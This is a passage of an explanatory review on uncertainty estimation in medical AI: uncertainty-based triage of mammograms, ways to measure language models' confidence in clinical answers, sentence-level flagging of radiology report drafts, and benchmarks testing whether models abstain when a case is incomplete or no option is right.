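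The study also did not measure reading time. The uncertain exams more often showed dense breasts, where tissue can hide a tumour. If the uncertain exams take longer to read, removing 38.1% of exams would save less than 38.1% of the reading time.

### High risk and high uncertainty

An exam can be high-risk without being uncertain. The table compares splitting exams by uncertainty with splitting them by risk. In the risk split, at least one radiologist reads every exam, with an assumed risk cut-off of 0.30 for a second reader.

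| Probability of malignancy | Entropy (nats) | Split by uncertainty | Split by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | Software reports it as normal | One radiologist |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | Two radiologists | Two radiologists |
| 0.98 | 0.10 | Software recalls the woman | Two radiologists |

Splitting exams by risk concentrates the cancers in the exams that two people read. Splitting them by the software's certainty did not do this in the Dutch study, where the uncertain exams had 8.6 cancers per 1,000 and the certain ones had 9.8. Radiologists would have had fewer exams to read, but cancer would have been about as rare in those exams as before. This matters because people miss rare targets more often, as Gommers notes.

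The strongest evidence so far on AI in breast screening comes from a randomised trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covers 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The software sorted exams by risk into single or double reading and also helped radiologists spot cancers.

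AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept any increase below 20%, so the trial met its goal, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, cite an earlier report from the trial that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

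This saving is larger than the Dutch one, even though a radiologist still read every exam. The trial is good evidence for using AI to decide how many radiologists should read an exam, but much weaker evidence for letting software replace both radiologists when it is confident, because a radiologist could still catch a cancer in an exam that the software had rated low-risk.

### Learning when to defer

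Verboom's team left exams to radiologists whenever the software was uncertain, without considering whether radiologists would do better on them. An earlier system, CoDoC, makes that comparison directly. Google researchers and their partners described it in a 2022 preprint and in Nature Medicine in 2023.

CoDoC is an add-on for an existing diagnostic model. It learns from the model's confidence score for each past case, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). From these it estimates how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score. If clinicians were right in 90% of past cases with scores near 0.4 and the model in 80%, CoDoC would generally defer new cases with such scores to a clinician. The choice also depends on how heavily the developers weigh missed disease against false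 positives. CoDoC tends to accept the model's decision when the score is very low or very high and to defer in between.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, smooth the estimates across neighbouring scores to get a single set of cut-offs. This avoids a problem with the simpler method of trying many pairs of cut-offs on past cases and keeping the best pair. A set of screening exams contains few cancers, so many pairs do equally well on it but may perform very differently on new patients.

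Researchers tested CoDoC on past exams of 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Compared with double reading, it reduced false positives by 25% and clinical workload by 66% without missing more cancers. In another set-up, it deferred to a single radiologist, who had to read only 15% of the exams. This set-up recalled 44 women per 1,000, while the diagnostic model alone found the same share of cancers but recalled 70 per 1,000.

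The researchers also tried CoDoC with five commercial products that look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It reduced false positives for three, but the researchers showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have significantly improved results for the other two. Deferring to clinicians helps only if the score separates the cases in which they do better from those in which the software does.

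### Clearing normal exams in 2026

Verboom called for further research, ideally a prospective trial that would follow patients while radiologists used the split. Other developers have since concentrated on clearing normal exams, which saves most of the work.

Shafie and colleagues trained a model to do this and put a statistical upper limit on the cancer rate among the exams it clears. If n cleared exams contain no cancers, the 99% upper limit u is the solution of

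(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.01

For 1,000 exams, the upper limit u is 0.0046, or 4.6 cancers per 1,000. Dutch screening finds about 7 per 1,000 among all women, so even if the software missed no cancers in 1,000 cleared exams, the risk could still be substantial. Showing that the risk is low would require far more exams.

The model cleared 19.7% of past exams from Newfoundland and Labrador at a setting meant to send 98% of cancers to radiologists. A version trained on exams from the United States and Australia cleared 13.0% of the Canadian exams at the same target, so distribution shift reduced the share cleared by about a third.

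In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara received European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening exams without a radiologist reading them. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, at least one radiologist still reads every other exam, and a monitoring system sets the threshold for each site and tracks changes in the site's mammography equipment. Vara's main study tested a different way of using the software, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

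## Estimating a language model's confidence in a medical answer

The Dutch mammogram software had two possible answers, malignant or not, so its developers could calculate uncertainty from a single probability. A language model can word one diagnosis in many ways, and it assigns a probability to each word rather than to the diagnosis. Researchers therefore use indirect methods to estimate confidence. These methods need different kinds of access to the model, and some require far more computation than others.

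### Five sources of a score

| Method | What it needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | Its text output | None, or one short follow-up question |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each word or part of a word | Almost none |
| Agreement between samples | Its text output | Often 10 to 20 full answers |
| Semantic entropy | Its text output and a way to group answers by meaning | The same samples, plus the grouping |
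| Internal states or reasoning text | The model's internal values or written reasoning, and past answers marked right or wrong | Little, once someone has trained the scoring model |

The simplest way to estimate a model's confidence in an answer is to ask the model. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, gives the model a question and a proposed answer, and asks how likely the answer is to be correct on a scale of 0 to 100. Another version averages the replies to four differently worded requests. This method works with any model, but the score is generated text like the rest of the model's output, and it isn't guaranteed to match how often the model is right.

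A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability as it writes. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their average is 0.73 and the probability of the whole sequence is 0.36. Both numbers reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about the diagnosis. The 0.5 might mean that two diseases were about equally likely, or only that two names for the same condition were, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". The sequence probability also falls as answers get longer.

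Sampling estimates confidence by comparing whole answers. The system runs the same question through the model several times, at a temperature (a setting that controls randomness) high enough for the answers to vary. The confidence score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy uses the same samples but also accounts for how the other answers are distributed.

The last group of methods examines the model's internals or its working. Before choosing a token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small statistical model trained to predict errors from these numbers. It needs access to the hidden states, which companies rarely give for their commercial models. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) orders the sources of confidence estimates by how much information they carry. The hidden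 states determine the token probabilities, which determine how the answers spread over different meanings, and each step can lose information.

### Working out semantic entropy

Suppose a model answers a question about a breathless patient ten times. Five answers are "pulmonary embolism" and two are "blood clot in the lung", which means the same thing. Two are pneumonia and one is a heart attack. The ten answers have three meanings, in shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

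H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80 nats

Without the grouping, the four different wordings would give 1.22 nats, and the extra 0.42 would come from word choice rather than doubt about the diagnosis. For ten samples, the value can range from 0 to ln 10, or about 2.30, when every answer has a different meaning.

According to Liang and colleagues, one common rule puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. This can be too strict for medicine. "Bacterial pneumonia" implies "pneumonia" but not the reverse, so the rule would put them in separate groups even where a doctor would see the same answer with more detail.

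Developers have to convert an entropy of 0.80 before anyone can read it as a probability. One way is to divide it by its highest possible value and subtract the result from 1. For a question with five options, the highest value is ln 5, or 1.61, so the confidence is 1 − 0.80/1.61 = 0.50. Another possible estimate is the most common answer's share of the samples, which is 0.70 for the same ten samples. At most one of these two estimates can be well calibrated for answers that split this way.

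If all ten answers are "pneumonia", the entropy is zero, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. Probes of the model's hidden state might detect some errors that the model repeats in every answer. Liang and colleagues give the example of a very small model that answered a maths question wrongly in the same way each time, although its hidden state resembled those linked to uncertainty. One example doesn't show how often probes would help with medical answers.

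Ten samples can also miss an answer the model rarely gives. If a model gives the correct diagnosis one time in ten, ten samples have a 35% chance of missing it.

### How much stated confidence is worth

In 2024, researchers compared these methods on diagnosis and treatment questions. They found that agreement between samples worked best and that the models' stated confidence was too high. Testoni and Calixto point out that this work covered few models, all of them now outdated.

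*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025) was a larger test of stated confidence. Twelve models answered 1,965 questions, made up of 655 exam questions from five specialties and two reworded versions of each. For every question, the models had to divide 100% between four options.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
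|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.5% | 76.4% |

The weaker models were the most overconfident. GPT-3.5 and Qwen2-7B were right less than half the time but stated about 75% to 83% confidence, while the two most accurate models were slightly underconfident on average. In all twelve models, confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. No model's average confidence was more than six percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In four models it was higher for wrong answers, though the difference was statistically significant only for Qwen2-7B.

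GPT-4o's confidence had a standard deviation of about 16 points for right answers and 14 for wrong ones. If these figures describe the spread over individual questions and the scores follow a bell curve, the 5.4-point gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers gives a rough AUROC estimate of 0.60. A doctor could learn very little from such confidence scores about whether a particular answer was right, even though the model's average confidence was not far from its accuracy.

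### Differences between specialties and question types

Testoni and Calixto tested stated confidence by having each model answer the question and then rate its answer. Larger models did better at this, but semantic entropy from ten samples gave the best results overall. Semantic entropy was easier to apply here than it would be in a clinic, because every question had four options and the researchers could group the answers by letter.

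The table shows semantic entropy results for six of their ten open models, from a run at a temperature of 1.0.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Reasoning | 83.7% | 0.85 | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | General | 78.4% | 0.87 | 0.040 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Reasoning | 76.7% | 0.90 | 0.119 |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | Biomedical | 69.9% | 0.86 | 0.093 |
| Mistral-7B | General | 47.4% | 0.67 | 0.078 |
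| Llama-3.2-3B | General | 42.2% | 0.87 | 0.101 |

Neither reasoning nor biomedical training reliably improved the scores. Raising the temperature from 0.6, the setting used in the main experiments, to 1.0 made DeepSeek-R1 less accurate and less well calibrated. A developer who changes the temperature should therefore check the calibration again.

Discrimination can vary considerably between specialties even when accuracy barely changes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 89% of cardiology questions and 90% of gastroenterology questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology. Each specialty had 145 questions and only about 15 errors, so some of this gap may be due to chance. In clinical psychology the AUROC was 0.95.

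In speech-language pathology, GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. The model answered only 31% of these questions correctly, and the ten open models also did little better than guessing. Yet the paper reports excellent calibration for GPT-4.1 in this specialty, with an average of 0.016 across ECE and the Brier score. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. With 31% accuracy and confidence scores unrelated to correctness, the Brier score alone should be at least about 0.21. The calibration figures for the OpenAI models therefore can't be on the usual scale, and it is safer to rely only on their AUROCs.

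Accuracy differed greatly by question type. The s1.1-32B model answered 85% of diagnosis questions correctly but only 62% of questions about procedures and operations. A confidence threshold chosen on diagnosis questions could therefore let through many more errors on procedure questions.

Testoni and Calixto also tried to estimate confidence without sampling several answers, by using the text that reasoning models write before they answer. They counted the tokens, the self-directed questions and the uses of the word "Wait" in this text. They fitted a regression that predicted correctness from the three counts, using 40% of the medical questions for training and the rest for testing. The resulting scores came close to semantic entropy in discrimination and calibration but needed only one answer per question.

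Both models tested made more errors when their reasoning was longer. But the word "Wait" in the reasoning lowered the predicted chance of a correct answer for DeepSeek-R1 and raised it for s1.1-32B, so developers would have to fit the regression separately for each model. In the less common specialties, the method still worked for DeepSeek-R1 but brought little improvement for s1.1-32B. The method also needs the full reasoning text, which was not available for the OpenAI models.

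The same study used conformal prediction to produce sets of answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and kept every option that appeared often enough, which meant at least 7 times for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Model | Sets that contained the right answer | Average options per set |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 1.18 |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 1.40 |
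| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 1.08 |

Llama-3.1-70B missed the target in all six specialties tested, despite its good calibration on semantic entropy. The biomedical model met the target overall but reached only 86.2% in infectious diseases. Lowering the threshold would help only up to a point, because for 4.6% of the questions none of Llama's 20 samples was correct, so no set built from them could have contained the right answer.

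### GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, June 2026) tested three reasoning models from 2025 and the older GPT-4o. Each model answered 94 multiple-choice ultrasound cases 20 times and gave a confidence estimate with every answer.

The researchers also devised a hybrid score, which multiplies an answer's share of the samples by its average stated confidence. If 12 of 20 samples choose option A with an average confidence of 80%, option A scores 0.6 × 80 = 48.

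| Model | Accuracy, majority of 20 | AUROC, first stated confidence | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, hybrid | ECE, first stated confidence | ECE, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.208 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.176 | 0.098 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.340 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.468 | 0.356 |

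The most accurate model had the least informative stated confidence. Sampling helped Gemini 3 Pro a great deal, GPT-5 slightly, and the other two not at all. With only 94 cases, each AUROC is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, so most of the differences within a row could be due to chance.

Han and colleagues recommend the hybrid, but they developed it on the same 94 cases, so it needs to be tested on new ones. Its better calibration may be partly because multiplying two numbers below 1 gives a smaller number, which helps when a model is overconfident but would make calibration worse when it is underconfident.

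Gemini 3 Pro's answers to the same case also usually agreed, even when they were wrong, so taking a majority vote did not correct the errors. The model got 70 cases right on its first answer and 68 by a majority vote of 20 answers.

Sampling was also slow. One GPT-5 answer took 71 seconds on average, while 20 took about 29 minutes and used about 128,000 tokens. A hospital could run the samples in parallel to cut the wait, but it would still pay for all of them. Han and colleagues found that about ten samples were enough for stable results. Stronger models have since replaced all four, and the scores may not apply to the newer models.

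### Scoring each word of a discharge summary

One score for a whole document is of little use when the error is a single drug name on a page of correct text. Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, score every token of a finished discharge summary instead. A language model reads the summary twice, once with the hospital's account of the patient's stay and once without it. The software then compares the probability of each token in the two readings:

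change = ln p(with the record) − ln p(without the record)

If the record raises the probability of a drug name from 0.01 to 0.50, the log probability rises by ln 50, or about 3.9. If the probability moves from 0.20 to 0.21, the log probability rises by about 0.05. In the second case, the drug name is plausible in that place, but the record gives it almost no support. The method therefore combines features of a confidence score and a grounding check.

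For the smaller models, the change in probability is one of up to 454 features. Others come from hidden states and neighbouring words. A classifier learned to combine these features from two sets of 100 summaries, one written by doctors and one by language models. Medical experts had marked the unsupported passages in both sets.

The main measure was AUPRC, which is roughly the average precision (positive predictive value) over all thresholds. Flagging tokens at random would score 0.073 on the doctors' summaries, where 7.3% of tokens were unsupported. Xiao and colleagues scored 0.60 on these summaries using Mistral-7B, compared with 0.09 for the best of eight older methods. On the model-written summaries, where about 2% of tokens were unsupported, the scores were 0.31 and 0.21.

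This drop would not have shown up in AUROC. With another model, BioMistral-7B, one version of the classifier had nearly the same AUROC on the doctors' summaries (0.89) and the model-written ones (0.88), but its AUPRC fell from 0.55 to 0.23.

The method processed 100 summaries in under 20 minutes on one graphics processor, while the sampling methods took about seven hours. However, it worked less well with larger models. On the doctors' summaries, its AUPRC was below 0.40 for both 70-billion-parameter models. Xiao and colleagues suggest that larger models are more confident in every context, or that their uncertainty is spread over more layers than the features covered. All the summaries were based on records from one hospital, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

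### Checking radiology drafts sentence by sentence

Some language models can draft a radiology report from a chest X-ray. Comparing whole drafts is a poor way to judge their accuracy, because two long reports nearly always differ somewhere. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) uses sampling to check each sentence instead.

RadFlag has the model write one radiology report at a low temperature and ten more at a higher one. GPT-4 then counts how many of the ten support each sentence of the first report. If the first report mentions a collapsed area of lung, a sampled report that leaves it out does not support that sentence. A normal finding counts as supported unless a sampled report contradicts it, because radiologists often don't list normal findings. Small differences, such as "mild" instead of "moderate", still count as support.

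The researchers tested RadFlag on two report-writing models, MedVersa and RaDialog. It flagged a MedVersa sentence if fewer than six of the ten samples supported it, and a RaDialog sentence if fewer than four did. The researchers set these thresholds on 300 reports, using a method related to conformal prediction, and tested them on another 208.

| | MedVersa | RaDialog |
|---|---|---|
| False sentences flagged | 147 of 522 (28%) | 153 of 644 (24%) |
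| Flagged sentences that were false | 147 of 201 (73%) | 153 of 214 (71%) |
| Sound sentences wrongly flagged | 54 of 906 (6%) | 61 of 711 (9%) |
| Unflagged sentences that were false | 375 of 1,227 (31%) | 491 of 1,141 (43%) |

Nearly three in four flags were right, so a radiologist could take them seriously. But unflagged sentences were not much more reliable than average. For MedVersa, 31% of them were false, compared with 37% of all sentences.

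The researchers allowed wrongly flagged sentences to make up at most 5% of all sentences, and both models met that limit. The false alarm rate, which is the share of sound sentences that were wrongly flagged, was 6% and 9% for the two models. A stricter limit of 2% raised the precision for MedVersa to 82%, but RadFlag then caught only 16% of the false sentences.

The high precision also depends on how many of the drafts' sentences were false. If only 5% of MedVersa's sentences were false and the check otherwise performed the same, it would flag about 14 false sentences and 57 correct ones in every 1,000, so only about one flag in five would be right.

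RadFlag worked well on sentences about medical devices and bones, but on sentences about the lungs, the heart and the lining of the lungs it flagged about as many correct sentences as false ones. Flagging whole reports was more useful than automatically deleting the flagged sentences, which did little to improve the reports. The 57 MedVersa reports with at least two flagged sentences contained 4.2 false sentences on average, compared with 1.9 in the others.

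GPT-4 also decided which sentences were truly false, by comparing them with the radiologist's report. Clinicians agreed with it on 84% of 547 sentences. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using the same model for both jobs may have made RadFlag look more accurate than it is. The handling of severity works in the opposite direction. A sampled report with a different severity still counted as support for a sentence, but a sentence with the wrong severity counted as false in the final tally, so RadFlag was likely to miss these errors.

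In *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) replace GPT-4 with a program that extracts body parts and findings from each sentence and labels every finding as present, absent or uncertain. A sentence's uncertainty is the share of its extracted items missing from each sampled report, averaged across the reports. If a sentence has four items, and one of two sampled reports contains all of them while the other contains only one, the sentence's uncertainty is (0 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.375.

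In 82.9% of reports, the most uncertain sentence was also the least accurate. In a report with seven sentences and no ties, picking a sentence at random would find the least accurate one only 14% of the time. Even a report without errors has a least accurate sentence, so the 82.9% figure does not measure how many false sentences the method would catch. For whole reports, Wang and colleagues found that rejecting the most uncertain 20% of RaDialog's drafts improved the accuracy score of the rest by 10%.

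Several later systems score sentences without generating ten extra reports. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025) trains a separate model to estimate the probability that each sentence is correct, given the X-ray and the clinical background. The training labels come from a program that was only 80% accurate on its own test set. About half the training sentences are false, so developers would need to recalibrate the probabilities for a report-writing model that makes fewer errors.

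*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) returns to the simplest method, asking the model for its confidence, but first trains the model to give calibrated answers. The training method, ConRad, uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. The trained model states its confidence in the whole report or in each claim. The paper reports that ConRad produced much better calibration than competing methods.

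*CogRad* (2026) uses the score to decide whether to rewrite a draft report, instead of showing the score to a radiologist. A small network scores each sentence, and if any sentence falls below 0.5, the software rewrites the whole report, because other sentences may refer back to the doubtful one. A false sentence in the new draft can still score above 0.5, so rewriting depends as much as flagging does on how well the score separates true sentences from false ones.

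## Declining to answer when a case is incomplete or no option is right

Researchers mostly test confidence scores on exam questions, where the right answer is among the options and the question gives enough information to find it. *OpenMedEval*, a comparison of 172 open models, notes that licensing exams present complete cases with a single correct answer, while doctors work with incomplete information and patients whose condition changes. A model can get a very high exam score by always picking the most plausible option, so the score doesn't show whether it would abstain when it should.

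To find out, researchers alter exam questions, either by removing the correct option or by withholding information needed to choose it.

### One question in three versions

The CHADS₂ score estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and age 75 or over, and two points for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

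Suppose an exam question describes a 68-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, high blood pressure and diabetes, but no heart failure and no previous stroke or mini-stroke. The options for her score are 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Version | Change | What a good system should do |
|---|---|---|
| As set | None | Answer 2 |
| Correct option removed | "None of the above" replaces 2 | Choose "none of the above", and ideally add that the score is 2 |
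| Key finding withheld | The question doesn't mention diabetes | Say that the score is 1 or 2, and ask whether she has diabetes |

When only the correct option is missing, the case still includes all the facts, so "insufficient information" would be the wrong reply. Answering 2 would be a guess if the case didn't mention diabetes, even if the patient turned out to have it.

Missing information doesn't always call for abstention, though. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the lowest and highest totals a patient could have and compares them with the threshold. If the lowest total meets the threshold or the highest falls below it, a doctor can decide without the missing information. The threshold here is 2, and the woman's total is between 1 and 2 because her diabetes status is unknown, so a doctor can't tell whether she is at high risk. If she had already had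 a stroke, her total would be 3 or 4 and she would be at high risk either way. A system that waited for a diabetes test before saying so would delay her treatment unnecessarily.

### When no option is right

Griot and colleagues published MetaMedQA in 2025 to test whether models recognise questions they can't answer. It has 1,373 questions, mostly in the style of the US licensing exam, and adds two options to the usual four. "None of the above" is correct for 115 questions and "I don't know or cannot answer" for 162, including 100 about an organ that doesn't exist. According to Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, GPT-4o with a basic prompt chose "I don't know" for only 3.7% of those 162 questions.

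They reran the test in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. It answered 94.6% of the ordinary questions correctly and recognised 73.9% of those where none of the options was right, but it chose "I don't know" for only 8.6% of the 162 unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions make up 12% of the test and account for 148 of the model's 237 errors.

The format partly explains the result, because the prompt didn't include a warning that some questions might be unanswerable. "None of the above" is also a defensible answer to a question about a fictional organ. Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to fixed options instead of writing text, chose it for 38 of the 100 such questions. It chose "I don't know" for 10 and, less defensibly, an ordinary answer for the other 52.

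*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams. It replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and asked the models for an answer and a confidence score.

| Model | Correct on the original questions | Abstained after the change | Wrong with confidence above 80% after the change |
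|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 was the most accurate model on the original questions but abstained only half as often as GPT-4o. Its confidence was more useful than its choices, falling on average from 81% to 69% when the correct option was removed. Withholding every answer with confidence of 80% or less would have stopped about three quarters of its wrong answers, but would probably also have withheld many correct answers to the original questions.

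The replacement option makes the models look worse than they are. The questions still contained all their information, so a model that had worked out the answer had no accurate option to choose. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, used "None of the other answers is correct" instead and told the models that such an option might be right. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash picked a wrong option on only 8% to 16% of 300 questions in the style of the US exam, and on 25% to 41% of 200 MedMCQA questions. Newer models and a fairer test both reduce the error rate, but they don't bring it close to zero.

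### When a key finding is missing

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested a range of open and commercial models on four versions of each question from two medical question sets. Two versions were complete, and two lacked key details that GPT-4.1-mini had identified and removed. One version of each kind included an option to abstain.

Adding the option to abstain increased the models' uncertainty far more than removing the key details did. Human reviewers judged abstention appropriate for 77.6% of a sample of the incomplete questions. The model abstained on 13.2% of those where it was appropriate, and 71.4% of all its abstentions in the sample were appropriate. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 49 questions, with 5 appropriate abstentions out of 7.

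The model rarely abstained unnecessarily, as Machcha and colleagues conclude, but only because it rarely abstained at all. Abstaining on questions picked at random would have been appropriate about 78% of the time, so there is no sign that the model could tell which questions called for abstaining.

A longer record can make models less likely to abstain when the answer is missing. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asks 1,500 questions about facts that don't appear in a set of dialogues based on patients' records. Four models abstained on 88% to 99% of the questions when given only the last visit, and on 70% to 91% when given the full history. With the full history, more than half of the genuine errors were invented values rather than facts confused between visits.

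Such tests can also count good answers as errors. When Afrasyab removed the patient description from MedMCQA questions, the models picked an ordinary option 86% to 92% of the time, because many of these short questions were still answerable without it.

### What raises abstention, and what it costs

Warning GPT-4o that some MetaMedQA questions might be unanswerable raised its use of "I don't know" on unanswerable questions from 3.7% to between 44% and 52%. General warnings about uncertainty had little effect in the study by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, but its questions were complete, so the models were right not to change their answers.

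Watanabe and colleagues measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of caution. They wrote 94 cases based on 16 clinical scores and asked eight models whether each patient met the threshold. In one prompt, they asked only for a decision. In a cautious prompt, they asked for step-by-step reasoning and encouraged the model to choose "Unable to determine" when uncertain. The table shows the share of correct replies for five of the models.

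| Model | Undecidable cases, basic prompt | Undecidable cases, cautious prompt | Incomplete but decidable cases, basic prompt | Incomplete but decidable cases, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 57% | 85% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57% | 77% | 93% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 69% | 80% | 72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 86% | 81% | 62% |

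Llama 4 Maverick improved on the undecidable cases but withheld many more answers it could have given. Watanabe and colleagues argue that this trade-off is inevitable because better results on one kind of case tended to go with worse results on the other across models and prompts. But in their own data, six of the eight models improved on the undecidable cases without doing worse on the decidable ones, although each model was tested on only about 30 cases of each kind.

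The number of correct answers lost to a confidence threshold is more predictable. On MetaMedQA, Jev gave a probability of at least 90% to 726 of its answers, and 48 of these were wrong. Withholding the rest would stop 298 of its 346 errors, but would also withhold 349 correct answers, about a third of its total correct answers. GPT-6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in 93% of its answers, so the same threshold would stop only 57 of its 237 errors and withhold 36 correct answers.

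Machcha and colleagues used conformal prediction to produce sets of possible answers, aiming for 90% of the sets to contain the correct one. They suggest that a system could abstain when the set is large. But removing key details from the questions barely enlarged the sets, so set size would be a weak warning that information is missing. If a hospital calibrated the threshold on complete questions, the 90% guarantee would also not hold for incomplete ones.

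Training may help models abstain more than longer reasoning does. Machcha and colleagues found that Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their "thinking" mode switched on. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention, though not specifically in medicine.

### Missing tests and missing knowledge

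A doctor can't tell from a low confidence score alone what to do next. If confidence is low because nobody has recorded whether the patient has diabetes, a question or a blood test can settle it. If it is low because the model lacks the rules for calculating CHADS₂, a stroke-risk score, testing the patient won't help, and the system should look up the rules or pass the case to someone who knows them.

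Watanabe and colleagues separated these causes by asking each model to explain every clinical score, then testing it only on the scores it had explained correctly. The remaining errors were therefore unlikely to come from not knowing the rules. In 102 of the 125 errors they examined, the model had assumed a plausible value for the missing item. Doctors sometimes do this too, since notes seldom list every disease a patient doesn't have, but they can check the missing item when the decision depends on it.

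Language models' stated confidence falls only slightly when a case is incomplete. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), missing information lowered it by about 5 points, and conflicting information had no significant effect.

### Confidence during a consultation

A model can also diagnose too early. A patient who reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever could have appendicitis, but gastroenteritis is more likely if the patient also has watery diarrhoea and two relatives fell ill after the same lunch. The model's confidence should start low and rise as such facts emerge.

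Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 between 1% and 100% of the information in 583 cases, in six steps, and compared 27 ways of estimating confidence. Diagnostic accuracy rose steadily with the amount of information. GPT-4.1's stated confidence rose with it, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, but these compare averages at only six levels of information. The best form of stated confidence only weakly distinguished correct individual diagnoses from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.68 across the two models.

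Their own method, MedConf, looks up the typical symptoms of the proposed disease and marks each as supported by, missing from or contradicted by what the patient has said. The model turns this list into a confidence score. For appendicitis in the example above, it gives 30 out of 100 because important symptoms are missing. The list also shows the doctor what to ask next. MedConf's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80.

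Ren and colleagues then used four of the methods to decide when a system should stop questioning a simulated patient. *MediQ* (2024) had used a similar design, in which the model rated its confidence before choosing to answer or ask another question.

| Confidence method | Average number of utterances | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Agreement between samples | 18.0 | 30% |
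| Stated confidence | 25.0 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

Token probabilities were high from the start, so the system stopped asking questions too early. MedConf was as accurate as stated confidence, with shorter consultations. Some of these differences may come from the chosen thresholds, since a higher threshold would have made any of the systems ask questions for longer. Even the best methods led to a wrong diagnosis in nearly two thirds of consultations.

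### Do newer systems ask for what is missing?

Most of these tests make a model choose from a list, but a chatbot can ask for missing information. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites earlier work in which prompting models to ask questions made their performance worse. More recently, in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), a prompt to identify missing information and ask about it raised the scores of all four models tested on HealthBench Professional, a set of clinical tasks. The developers then used the prompt to produce training examples for their own model.

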